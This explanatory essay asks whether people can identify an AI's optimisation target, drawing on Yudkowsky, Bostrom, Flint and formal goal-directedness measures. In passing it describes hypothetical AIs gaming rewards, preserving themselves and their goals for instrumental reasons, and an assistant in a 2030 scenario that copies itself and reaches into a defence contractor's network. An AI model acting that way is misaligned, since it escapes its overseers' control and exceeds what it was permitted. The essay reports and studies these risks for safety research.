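# Can humans understand an AI's goals? Optimisation targets in systems unlike human minds

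## What the question is and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence can push events towards certain outcomes, and keep doing so despite obstacles, without wanting anything the way a person does. Writers on AI safety use the term "optimisation target" for the outcomes that a system's behaviour steers towards. An optimisation process is anything that reliably moves the world into a small, specifiable set of outcomes, whether or not it has a mind; natural selection is the usual example. These terms let people discuss where a machine is heading without first settling whether it has desires, but they leave open whether a person could understand its target.

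A hypothetical city hands its traffic signals to a trained AI. Each evening the roads settle into one of a family of patterns of queues and flows. When engineers close a bridge, the controller redirects traffic until the roads return to a pattern in that family. When they close a tunnel instead, it restores such a pattern in a different way. The engineers have thousands of snapshots of evenings that the controller leaves alone and thousands of evenings that it acts to change. Differences in journey time, fuel use or how evenly the queues are spread do not explain which evenings fall into which group, and nobody has found a description of the first group that is shorter than a list of the snapshots in it.

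People easily confuse three questions about this controller: whether it has a target, whether anyone can state that target in human concepts, and whether people can discover what it is.

The recoveries are evidence of a target, though weaker evidence than they look. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length study of how to design safe goal systems, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagines an adding machine that evolution has equipped with separate reflexes. It adds 4 to 63, 5 to 62 and 7 to 60, so an observer would conclude that it aims at 67. Then it adds 8 to 61 and gets 69. The machine has separate reflexes that usually produce 67, but no goal of reaching it. The traffic controller might work the same way.

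Even if it does have a target, people may not be able to say what that target is. Yudkowsky's standard example of goal-oriented behaviour is a thermostat that starts the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. An astronomical number of physical arrangements count as success, but people can describe them all by saying that the house is at 73 degrees. They have no such description for the evening patterns, perhaps because nobody has looked hard enough, or perhaps because what unites the patterns is an alien concept, one for which people have no word or ready equivalent.

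Discovering a target is also a separate problem from describing it. A controller might pursue something that a child could state, such as keeping the mayor's street clear, without its engineers ever finding out. Or the engineers might train a second program to predict, snapshot by snapshot, which evenings the controller will leave alone, and so be able to forecast the target without being able to say what it is. Watching a system can also mislead, because what it does depends on its model of the world as well as on its target. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge puts the sponge in water, but so does a mind that wants a burnt sponge and believes that water burns.

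### Utility function, policy, reward and goals

The same controller, cut down to a single junction, can carry the technical terms.

A utility function is a rule U that gives each outcome a number, so that higher numbers mark preferred outcomes. Let U be minus the total minutes that drivers spend waiting. A system that maximises expected utility scores each action *a* by adding up the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

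EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose that holding the light green for the main road leads to 100 minutes of waiting four times in five, and to 300 minutes the fifth time. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−300) = −140. If switching to the side road always leads to 150 minutes of waiting, the system holds the green. The definition doesn't require U to be short or possible to put into words. A function that gives 1 to every evening the full-sized controller would leave alone, and 0 to every other evening, is a valid utility function, but writing down the symbol U doesn't help anyone find out what those evenings have in common.

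A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. For example, a traffic-light controller's policy might include keeping the main road's light green nine times in ten when more than twelve cars are on that road. A policy need not specify outcomes, so an engineer could have the whole policy, as the numbers inside a neural network, and not know what it tends to bring about.

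Reward is the score that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Suppose road sensors count stationary cars every minute, and the training program subtracts the count from the controller's score. Anyone with access to the training code can read this rule, but the trained controller may not be pursuing a low count or short waits. A controller that gets drivers home quickly earns a high reward, and so does one that holds queues in side streets without sensors. Once training stops, the score may no longer affect what the controller does.

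Some philosophers tie goal and reward more closely. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that the reward function determines the final goal of a system trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), provided that "goal" means little more than a pattern in behaviour. He cites game-playing programs that circle indefinitely because circling earns points. These cases show behaviour following reward in the setting where the program earned it, but not what the program would do in a setting where circling didn't earn points. That is a good reason to keep "goal" and "reward" as separate terms.

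A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does. Yudkowsky calls the two kinds supergoals and subgoals, and he also uses the example of a traffic controller. It needs 512 GB of memory to model congestion well, and it models congestion in order to reduce it. Its behaviour then depends heavily on whether reducing congestion is itself a means to something else. In a Friendly system it would be, because people want to arrive on time and the controller helps them if doing so doesn't harm anyone else. A system that had reducing congestion as a final goal might start running over pedestrians to raise speeds, without any malice,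 because nothing in its goals counts against it.

An instrumental goal gets its value from the goals it helps achieve. In one of Yudkowsky's worked examples, an action is worth 14.81 points more to a system than not taking it. An event with an 83% chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29 points. If circumstances change and the action's value drops to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35. A list of a system's instrumental goals may therefore soon need to be redone, even though the final goal has not changed. With enough computing power, a system could in principle do without subgoals and judge every action directly by the final goal.

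### Friendly AI and the invariant target

Yudkowsky needed these distinctions because he was trying to design an AI whose effects would be good for people, and he coined the term Friendly AI for it. In 2001 he defined the term as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The system has to behave in ways a person would roughly call friendly, but it need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. He ruled out designs that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since he expected them to fail in the long term. He cared less about the exact content of good behaviour than about how a system would acquire and correct it, because he thought programmers were nearly certain to get some of it wrong.

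Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned to what such a system should aim at. He writes that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence". He says its designers must keep a well-specified "abstract invariant" in place while the system rewrites itself, choose something nice for it to do, and find a framework for the invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species, which he calls the hard part.

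The phrase "invariant optimization target" appears a little later, in a list of easy ways to destroy humanity. One way is to build a system that modifies itself by probabilistic steps, as directed evolution does, and so fails to maintain such a target. The next entry describes people who keep an invariant fixed but lack the understanding to choose one that does what they think it does. So the phrase refers to a design requirement, that the target stay constant as the system modifies itself. Yudkowsky's plan depends on programmers who understand the target they pick, and he was not claiming that machines have targets beyond human comprehension. His two examples of failure are also easy to state. An AI built around a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of total reward, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

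Yudkowsky's own candidate for the target was coherent extrapolated volition. He uses a person's volition to mean what they would choose if they were better informed. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense Fred wants box B. Extrapolation goes much further, to what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The result is coherent to the extent that these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three possible problems: the extrapolation may be unpredictable (spread), contradict itself (muddle), or produce a result that is hard to explain to the person it started from (distance). At long distance, people would find their own extrapolated volition completely incomprehensible, and he would give such a volition strong power to veto but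 weak power to command. He meant coherent extrapolated volition as an "initial dynamic", a way of asking what people want that could later replace itself. He also stated in the essay that it was already obsolete.

Yudkowsky argues that a short list of good principles would not capture human values. He uses the formalism above to write those values as a sum of components U₁(x), U₂(x), U₃(x) and so on into the hundreds, one for each drive in human psychology. Ten commandments would at best transfer rough copies of the first ten, and a powerful system would then act without regard for the rest. It might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He grants that this is a simplification, because human psychology does not really run on utility functions. If he is right, human values are themselves a target that people recognise case by case but cannot write out in full,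 so the traffic controller's unlisted target is less peculiar to machines than it first seemed. Whether such opacity, in machines or in people, defeats Friendly AI is a separate dispute.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a system can use for any end. If he is right, knowing that a system is highly intelligent does little to narrow the search for its target.

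He qualifies the thesis by noting that a very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

Other philosophers expect a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than humans, to arrive at moral goals. Müller and Cannon argue that a mind able to reconsider its goals should recognise that single-mindedly making paperclips is not worthwhile, while Railton suggests that responsiveness to evidence and to ethical considerations may develop together. Häggström sets out another argument, in which a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally if there are knowable objective moral truths and if sincerely judging that one ought to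 do something always brings some motivation to do it.

Dung replies that giving correct answers to moral questions does not entail caring about them. He answers Häggström's argument by saying that if a machine pronounced killing wrong and then killed everyone, it would, on the strict view of moral judgement, merely not count as making moral judgements. He adds, "This is not comforting". He leaves open whether every reward could train abilities as broad as a superintelligence would need. If not, great ability would put some limits on goals.

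A goal can be alien, in the sense that no human would hold it, and still be easy to understand. Bostrom's examples of inhuman goals are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi and maximising the number of paperclips, each of which can be stated in a few words. People can therefore read too much into his orthogonality thesis if they take it to mean that an AI's goals would be incomprehensible. Bostrom comes closer to describing incomprehensible goals when he allows for an optimisation process so alien in its makeup that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires.

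Even then, he thinks some prediction is possible. If the designers were competent, the system will probably pursue the goals they meant to give it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system instrumental reasons to stay in existence and to keep that goal unchanged, so an observer could foresee some of its behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

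### Anthropomorphism as a faulty method of prediction

People tend to predict what a machine will do by asking what they would do in its place. In this report, "anthropomorphism" means that error, not the loose habit of speech in which someone complains that the car didn't want to start. Read the Sequences' *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on why fictional aliens are so rarely alien, traces the error to the way people predict one another. Nobody can work out another person's behaviour neuron by neuron, so people set their own brain to imitate the other one and see what comes out. The essay calls this "empathic inference". It works tolerably well between people because both brains have the same complicated machinery. When the machinery differs, the procedure still produces an answer, and the answer feels just as convincing.

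Biologists have made this mistake about natural selection. According to Read the Sequences' *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, some of them believed before 1966 that predators would voluntarily restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Michael J. Wade later created the nearly impossible conditions under which selection acts on whole groups in the laboratory. His animals adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. This also holds numbers down, but people don't think of it when they imagine being a considerate predator.

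Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that controls a city's traffic and has a subgoal of having 512 GB of memory. Someone who hates the machine removes 1 GB. An onlooker expects it to feel resentment, because a person treated like that would feel attacked and think of hitting back. The machine registers a conflict with its subgoal. It has no built-in reason to classify the event as an injury to itself rather than to its memory or to the city's traffic control, and it would have to invent the idea of retaliation from scratch. Vocabulary can bring in the same assumptions unnoticed, which is why *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses "final goals" instead of "ethics" for artificial agents.

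The opposite mistake is to assume that a machine must behave like a stereotype of a machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this mechanomorphism. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later he lost a match to it. Deep Blue searched through possible moves for winning ones, without enjoying chess or wishing to prove itself, but to its opponent this looked like inspiration. An opponent could have predicted it well by expecting it to play for a win, but not by expecting it to tire, gloat or lose heart.

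A machine may still resemble people in some respect, and the supplement recommends looking at how its makers built it and how it behaves. In 2001 Yudkowsky was writing partly for readers who were already sure that the first AIs would be humanlike. He asked them to picture an alien AI clearly before comparing it with a humanlike one.

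## Describing an optimiser without assuming a human-like mind

Yudkowsky himself found it hard to stop assuming a human-like mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that in 2002 he thought he had given up humanlike pictures of AI, but he was still using the human brain as his starting point. When Emil Gilliam pointed this out, Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard to build, because engineers couldn't understand such a design while building it. He later came to regard this answer as an excuse. Someone who doesn't understand intelligence may assume that an AI has to resemble the brain, just as someone who doesn't understand flight may assume that a flying machine needs feathers.

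### From minds to optimisation processes

Yudkowsky at first knew of two sources of very improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection. He thought of them as opposites, since people look ahead and natural selection blindly tries everything out in reality. He changed his mind while trying to write a science-fiction story involving a device that neither thinks nor evolved. By some physical effect, the device makes a certain outcome happen, along with whatever had to come before it. If it fixes that a lamp is lit at noon, then the current must have been on a minute earlier, and somebody must have mended the fuse before that, although the device planned neither event. With this third example, he had to ask what all three shared. He answered that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does so an optimisation process.

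He dropped the word "goal" because, he argues, someone who imagines a goal also imagines an agent that wants it, and then asks whether the AI will realise that its goals aren't the ones its programmers meant, or whether it will be wise enough to choose between goals. These questions make no sense for the device that lights the lamp. They may still make sense for an AI, which could well have an accurate model of what its programmers meant. But anyone who expects it to act on that model has to explain what in the machine would make it do so. LessWrong Wiki's *Really powerful optimization process*, a short glossary entry from the forum where much of this discussion took place, recommends the phrase for the same reason, since "artificial intelligence" can make people picture something humanlike.

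The question "what will the AI want?" also assumes that AIs have enough in common to share an answer. Yudkowsky calls it a trick question in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). His map of possible minds shows all human minds as one tiny dot. Around it are minds smarter than people but still recognisable as people, then whatever those might grow into, and then a much larger region that includes most AIs. All of these minds fall within a still larger space of optimisation processes. That space also contains natural selection, which is not a mind because it consists only of copying, mutation and death. Bostrom makes the same point about scale with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their brains would look nearly identical side by side, and their personalities seem vastly different only because people compare them with other humans.

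Yudkowsky adds a counting argument. About two to the power of a trillion minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true. This is a good reason to distrust claims that "no AI would ever" do something. The argument doesn't show how likely engineers are to build any particular kind of mind, because nearly all of these designs will never exist and the methods people use may favour a small subset of them.

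Readers objected to other parts of the essay. Yudkowsky had written that two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share an ancient molecular machine for making energy. One commenter replied that *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu share the word "the". Another asked what a mind is, if brains count, natural selection doesn't, and AIXI (Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power) may or may not. This second objection supports the new vocabulary, because we can ask which outcomes AIXI would steer towards without settling whether it has a mind. The vocabulary doesn't fit every mind, though. When a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that his own mind was no optimisation process of the kind described, Yudkowsky agreed that not all minds are good optimisers and that humans in particular are "hacks".

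### Optimisation power in bits

If a city controller and natural selection both squeeze the future, it should be possible to say how hard each of them squeezes. Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Optimization* and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (both 2008). To apply it, someone has to supply a ranking of the possible outcomes and a weight for each of them. Where the outcomes are finite in number and equally weighted, counting is enough. The optimisation power of reaching outcome *x* is then

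OP(x) = log₂ (1 / fraction of outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

Suppose engineers sort a junction's possible evenings into 1,024 equally weighted states, and four of them tie for the least waiting. If the evening ends in one of those four, the fraction of states at least as good is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the result is 8 bits. Each further bit means a target half as large. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because interesting targets are so small. A one-in-a-million result comes to about 20 bits, and someone shuffling letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

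Now an engineer adds another 1,024 states to the list, all worse, such as evenings when the junction is flooded. The fraction becomes 4/2,048, or 1/512, and the score rises to 9 bits, although the controller, the junction and the evening haven't changed. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else, and *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks what exactly "a million random tries" means. The phrase has no definite meaning without an agreed list to draw from.

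*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces counting with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system had done nothing. Optimisation power becomes the logarithm of one over the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If the 1,024 original states were equally likely by default and the floods would almost never have happened, adding the floods leaves the score at about 8 bits. But someone now has to specify the default distribution. One reader commented that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A default distribution that captures this already contains most of the information we wanted from the measure.

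The same reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. So the score measures how unlikely a result is, and is little guide to how clever the system was or how hard it worked. Yudkowsky would accept some of this, since he defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, or power divided by the resources spent. He calls natural selection stupid by human standards for that reason, even though human engineers can't yet build a butterfly. The score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second best of three equally weighted outcomes always scores log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits, whether it was nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

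The ranking of possible outcomes needs as much care as the list of them. If someone flips a coin 30 times, there are 2³⁰ possible sequences, a little over a billion. Anyone who decides afterwards to rank the resulting jumble of heads and tails first can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation. To guard against this, Yudkowsky asks whether naming the target shortens the whole description of what happened. Naming the coin's sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30, so the description gets no shorter. Naming a strong chess program's target does shorten it, because "it wins" is short and rules out most of what might have happened on the board.

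### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, focuses on how a system responds to disturbance rather than how improbable its end state is. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any point in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller target set, and still does so if disturbed along the way. The system includes everything physically involved, both the thing doing the optimising and the thing being optimised.

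His first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If a programmer overwrites the guess halfway through, the program adjusts the new number and eventually reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or return a wrong result after a change like that.

A ball in a bowl also passes. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, even if someone flicks it on the way down. But it copes with few kinds of disturbance. A barrier stops it, and a cube in its place might not roll at all. Flint, who uses a valley for his example, adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, so the combined system is more robust. It also has new weaknesses, because changing a few memory cells could disable the robot, or reverse a sign in its code so that it sends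 the ball to the highest point. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree.

He mentions heat regulators only in passing, but a thermostat that keeps a house between 72 and 74 degrees fits the definition well. The system consists of the house and its air, the heater, the air conditioner, the thermostat and a power supply. The basin contains every indoor temperature that the heater and air conditioner can correct in the day's weather, and the target set contains every arrangement of the air in which the house is between 72 and 74 degrees. The system is robust to changes in the air, so if someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature drops and then recovers. It isn't robust to a false reading, so if someone holds a match under the sensor, the air conditioner runs and the house gets cold.

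Turning a thermostat's dial by five degrees makes the same equipment steer the house to a different temperature range. Flint calls this retargetability, meaning that a tiny change produces an equally robust system with a different target. By contrast, changing where a ball settles in a bowl would require reshaping the bowl.

A tree is harder to classify by intuition. Its target set contains every configuration in which it has grown to full size, and this set is very large because the branches can divide in so many ways. Cutting off a branch changes which member of the set the tree reaches. Cutting through the trunk at the base may only cause the tree to sprout a new one. Yet the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection shaped the seed, but it doesn't drive the growth of an individual tree, and the DNA does nothing without the machinery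 of the cells around it. To change the shape of the leaves, someone would have to alter the DNA in all the tree's cells at once. Flint uses "duality" for the degree to which an observer can separate the engine of optimisation from its object, which is easy in the heated house and impossible in the tree.

Some systems are not optimisers under Flint's definition. Moving one billiard ball while the others are in motion changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. Daniel Filan had used a bottle cap as a counterexample to looser definitions, since a cap confines water to a tiny fraction of the places it could be. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the water starts inside the bottle and a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

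*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers who work on the mathematics of agents, accepts that a ball in a bowl counts as an optimiser, though many people will still feel it shouldn't, and keeps the word "agents" for the more interesting cases. The page also acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted. Flint's definition shares a difficulty with the measure in bits. A program that only sets a variable to zero has a target set of one value. If a programmer gives the variable more digits, the basin grows enormously while the target set stays the same, so the program looks like a much more impressive optimiser even though its task is no harder.

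### What an observer can predict without psychology

Describing a system by its target is useful when the outcome is predictable but disturbances and detail make a step-by-step forecast impossible. Yudkowsky observes that someone playing chess against Deep Blue can predict that Deep Blue will win, but not its moves or the final position. In billiards, by contrast, the only way to forecast where the balls will stop is to work through every collision.

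The chess forecast depends on knowing what counts as a win. The engineers watching the opaque traffic controller don't know what counts as success for it, so Bostrom's three routes to prediction matter here: competent design, inheritance from a human brain, and convergent instrumental reasons, which hold for almost any final goal.

The design route can begin before the system exists. But the traffic engineers wanted shorter journeys, and that goal doesn't explain the choices their controller makes, so the design route has probably already failed for them. Bostrom advises caution about inheritance because the copying or later enhancements could corrupt the human motives. He was discussing a faithful emulation of a brain, which is a much closer copy than a network trained on human writing.

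Forecasts based on convergent instrumental reasons require the least knowledge of the system. If the traffic controller could plan well ahead, it would have a reason to keep its sensors working, whatever kind of evening it was trying to bring about. These forecasts become more reliable as the system becomes more intelligent, since it is more likely to notice what would serve its ends. In a parallel example from Yudkowsky, a visitor who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could tell that they were extremely good at moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

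Bostrom lists exceptions even to agents' tendency to preserve their final goals. An agent might change a goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or delete part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and will almost never matter. A more basic limit is that we can predict much of an agent's behaviour from its instrumental reasons without learning its final goal. A planner that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips both have reasons to stay in existence and keep their goals, so watching them do these things doesn't show which is which.

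### The case for and against target language

The main benefit of describing a system as an optimiser is that it makes people ask what mechanism would produce the behaviour they expect. People who say a traffic controller "wants" shorter queues can easily credit it with a human officer's common sense. They are more likely to ask what in the system would keep pedestrians alive if they describe it as steering towards short queues.

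Describing an optimiser doesn't require attributing feelings to it either. Bostrom avoids the word "drive", Stephen Omohundro's term for tendencies that nearly all advanced AIs would share, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He notes that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Changing the noun for an optimiser may not achieve much by itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verbs such as "say" encourage readers to treat the grammatical subject as an intentional speaker. "The process steers the future" has the same grammar. People also make this mistake without words. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, people watching an animation of moving triangles and circles saw pursuit, conflict, fear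 and escape.

Even in neutral vocabulary, someone also has to choose what counts as an outcome and how the outcomes are ranked. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* argued that a program that outputs A, then B, then A again for ever maximises nothing. He is right if the only possible outcomes are A and B, because the program keeps leaving whichever one ranks higher. Another commenter replied that the program is a perfect optimiser under a ranking that puts endless alternation at the top, which is true if the outcomes are whole histories. But any behaviour is then optimal under some ranking, so we learn nothing about a system from being told that it has a target. To make a claim that could turn out false, a speaker has to fix the outcomes and the ranking before looking at the behaviour.

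A third choice is where to draw the system's boundary. Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser that aims at making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This is a fair answer about the liver, but it is less satisfactory when people need to know which machine to switch off.

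*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, and some of the other programs involved no longer exist. Bostrom had earlier suggested that in a population of programs that copy and merge, it may be better to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. That is sensible in theory, but an investigator who doesn't yet know the values can't use them to decide where to look. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law draw the boundary by giving groups of AIs a kind of corporation, owned by humans, through which to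 hold money and computing power. They expect AIs to share control of a corporation only with others that have the same goals, so that coherent units would form over time, but nobody has yet tried this.

The word "target" can also mislead by suggesting that the aim is written down somewhere inside the system. The thermostat does store its target, as the setting on the dial, but the ball doesn't, and no single place in a tree holds a plan of the grown tree. Flint thinks that people expect a central mind with central intentions because they believe they have one themselves, and he doubts that human minds are that centralised. A network may likewise have a target without containing a line that states it. A system can also have more than one target, or a target with no fixed end point. In Flint's example of a person making money, there is no bank balance at which the task is finished.

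Some writers keep everyday words such as "wants" without implying feelings. Yudkowsky continued to write about what a mind "wants", on condition that the word improves prediction. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads adds nothing. By this standard a thermostat hardly wants anything, since a rule about two temperatures describes it completely, and a powerful enough observer might not need the word even to describe people. Whether "wants" is the right word therefore depends partly on the observer. Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, raises the same issue. Flint's definition avoids it, because the heated house returns to its temperature band after a disturbance whether or not anyone understands the wiring.

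Arbel and colleagues say that AIs have their own goals. They call the logic "purely pragmatic" and make no claim about consciousness, but they mean something stronger than a target in Flint's sense. They expect a competent AI to refrain from harmful behaviour if the law threatens a penalty that would set its goal back. To respond to that threat, the AI has to represent what would follow from its actions and choose accordingly. Their use of "goal" includes this ability, which a ball rolling downhill lacks.

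Freire and colleagues accept "as-if" descriptions of an AI's goals but treat intention and understanding as separate questions that need their own evidence. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. The term avoids attributing human motives to the system, but it assumes that the objectives come from humans. Arbel and colleagues hold that an AI's objectives emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. If they are right, calling a system an "agentic tool" assumes an answer to the question an investigator most needs to leave open, which is where its objectives come from.

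## How to tell whether a system has a target, and which one

An investigator can study an AI's behaviour without settling where its objectives come from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a test of when behaviour justifies talk of goals. An observer may treat a system as a rational agent for as long as doing so helps to predict what it does. The chess computer Deep Blue passes this test, whatever was going on inside it. But the test is incomplete without a baseline that goal-based predictions have to beat.

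### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests whether a system has a target by comparing two hypotheses. If the system is a device, it follows some rule that maps inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it acts, more or less competently, to maximise some utility function. Any system fits both descriptions to some degree, so the observer asks which one predicts its behaviour better.

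They take three examples from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", and the goal description, "keep the room near the setting", are about equally short. The third example is the policy network of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. This network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. So a purely reactive system can still be best described by its goal.

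To make the comparison, let D be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the device rules under consideration, and let G be the same average over all the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule determines the triangle's next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons, making mistakes at some rate. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of D and of G, so a lower number means a better explanation.

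| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

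The slow triangle still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would rarely have got there. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. When the agent hypothesis allowed goals to change occasionally, it scored 30.3 against 64.5 for the device hypothesis, where lower is better. When goals had to stay fixed, the agent hypothesis's score rose to 92.1, making the device hypothesis the better fit. The behaviour was identical, so the result depended on whether the observer allowed an agent to change its goals.

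The result also depended on the list of goals. When the triangle followed the walls, an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them, but the device hypothesis won because avoiding walls was not among the four candidate goals, all of which were balloons. A traffic controller with a target that nobody has thought of could be classed as a device for the same reason.

Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version that considers every goal a computer could represent and gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Nobody can compute this version. Its device rules also include programs that take a goal and work out the best action, so the device hypothesis can imitate any agent by adding a fixed amount to the length of the description. If the observer also penalises slow programs, the device hypothesis may lose too often and everything may look like an agent, so they suggest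 penalising goals to compensate. They present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's assumptions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and runs one way or the other. The score measures how strongly its movements indicate that the cheese is its goal.

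The calculation begins with a candidate utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Next, the observer works out what to expect from a mouse with this utility function at every level of success, so that a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Several policies reach that average. For example, the mouse might always run to cheese on the left but only six times in ten to cheese on the right. That policy includes a bias to the left, which the utility function gives no reason to expect. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the policy with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one that still reaches the average. At 0.6, this mouse runs to the cheese eight times in ten on either side. The policies for all the levels have the form

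P(runs to the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is a "rationality parameter". When β is 0 the mouse tosses a coin. When β is ln 2, about 0.69, it runs to the cheese with probability 0.8, and as β grows the probability approaches 1.

Finally, the observer finds the policy in this family that best predicts the real mouse and measures how far it beats chance. Accuracy here is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the mouse did. For a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8:

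Best prediction: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Coin toss: ln 0.5 = −0.69

Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and a large negative β predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. They note that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance. Without the sign, an observer learns that cheese explains the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

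The score stays the same if someone doubles every utility, as it should, because the choice of units is arbitrary. An older technique would instead rate the same mouse as more strongly directed at cheese worth 2 points than at cheese worth 1. The score is always zero for outcomes that the system cannot affect. But its maximum grows with the number of decisions, because each one is another chance to see evidence. For two choices like the mouse's, the maximum is 1.39. Comparing raw scores from a long task and a short one would therefore be misleading.

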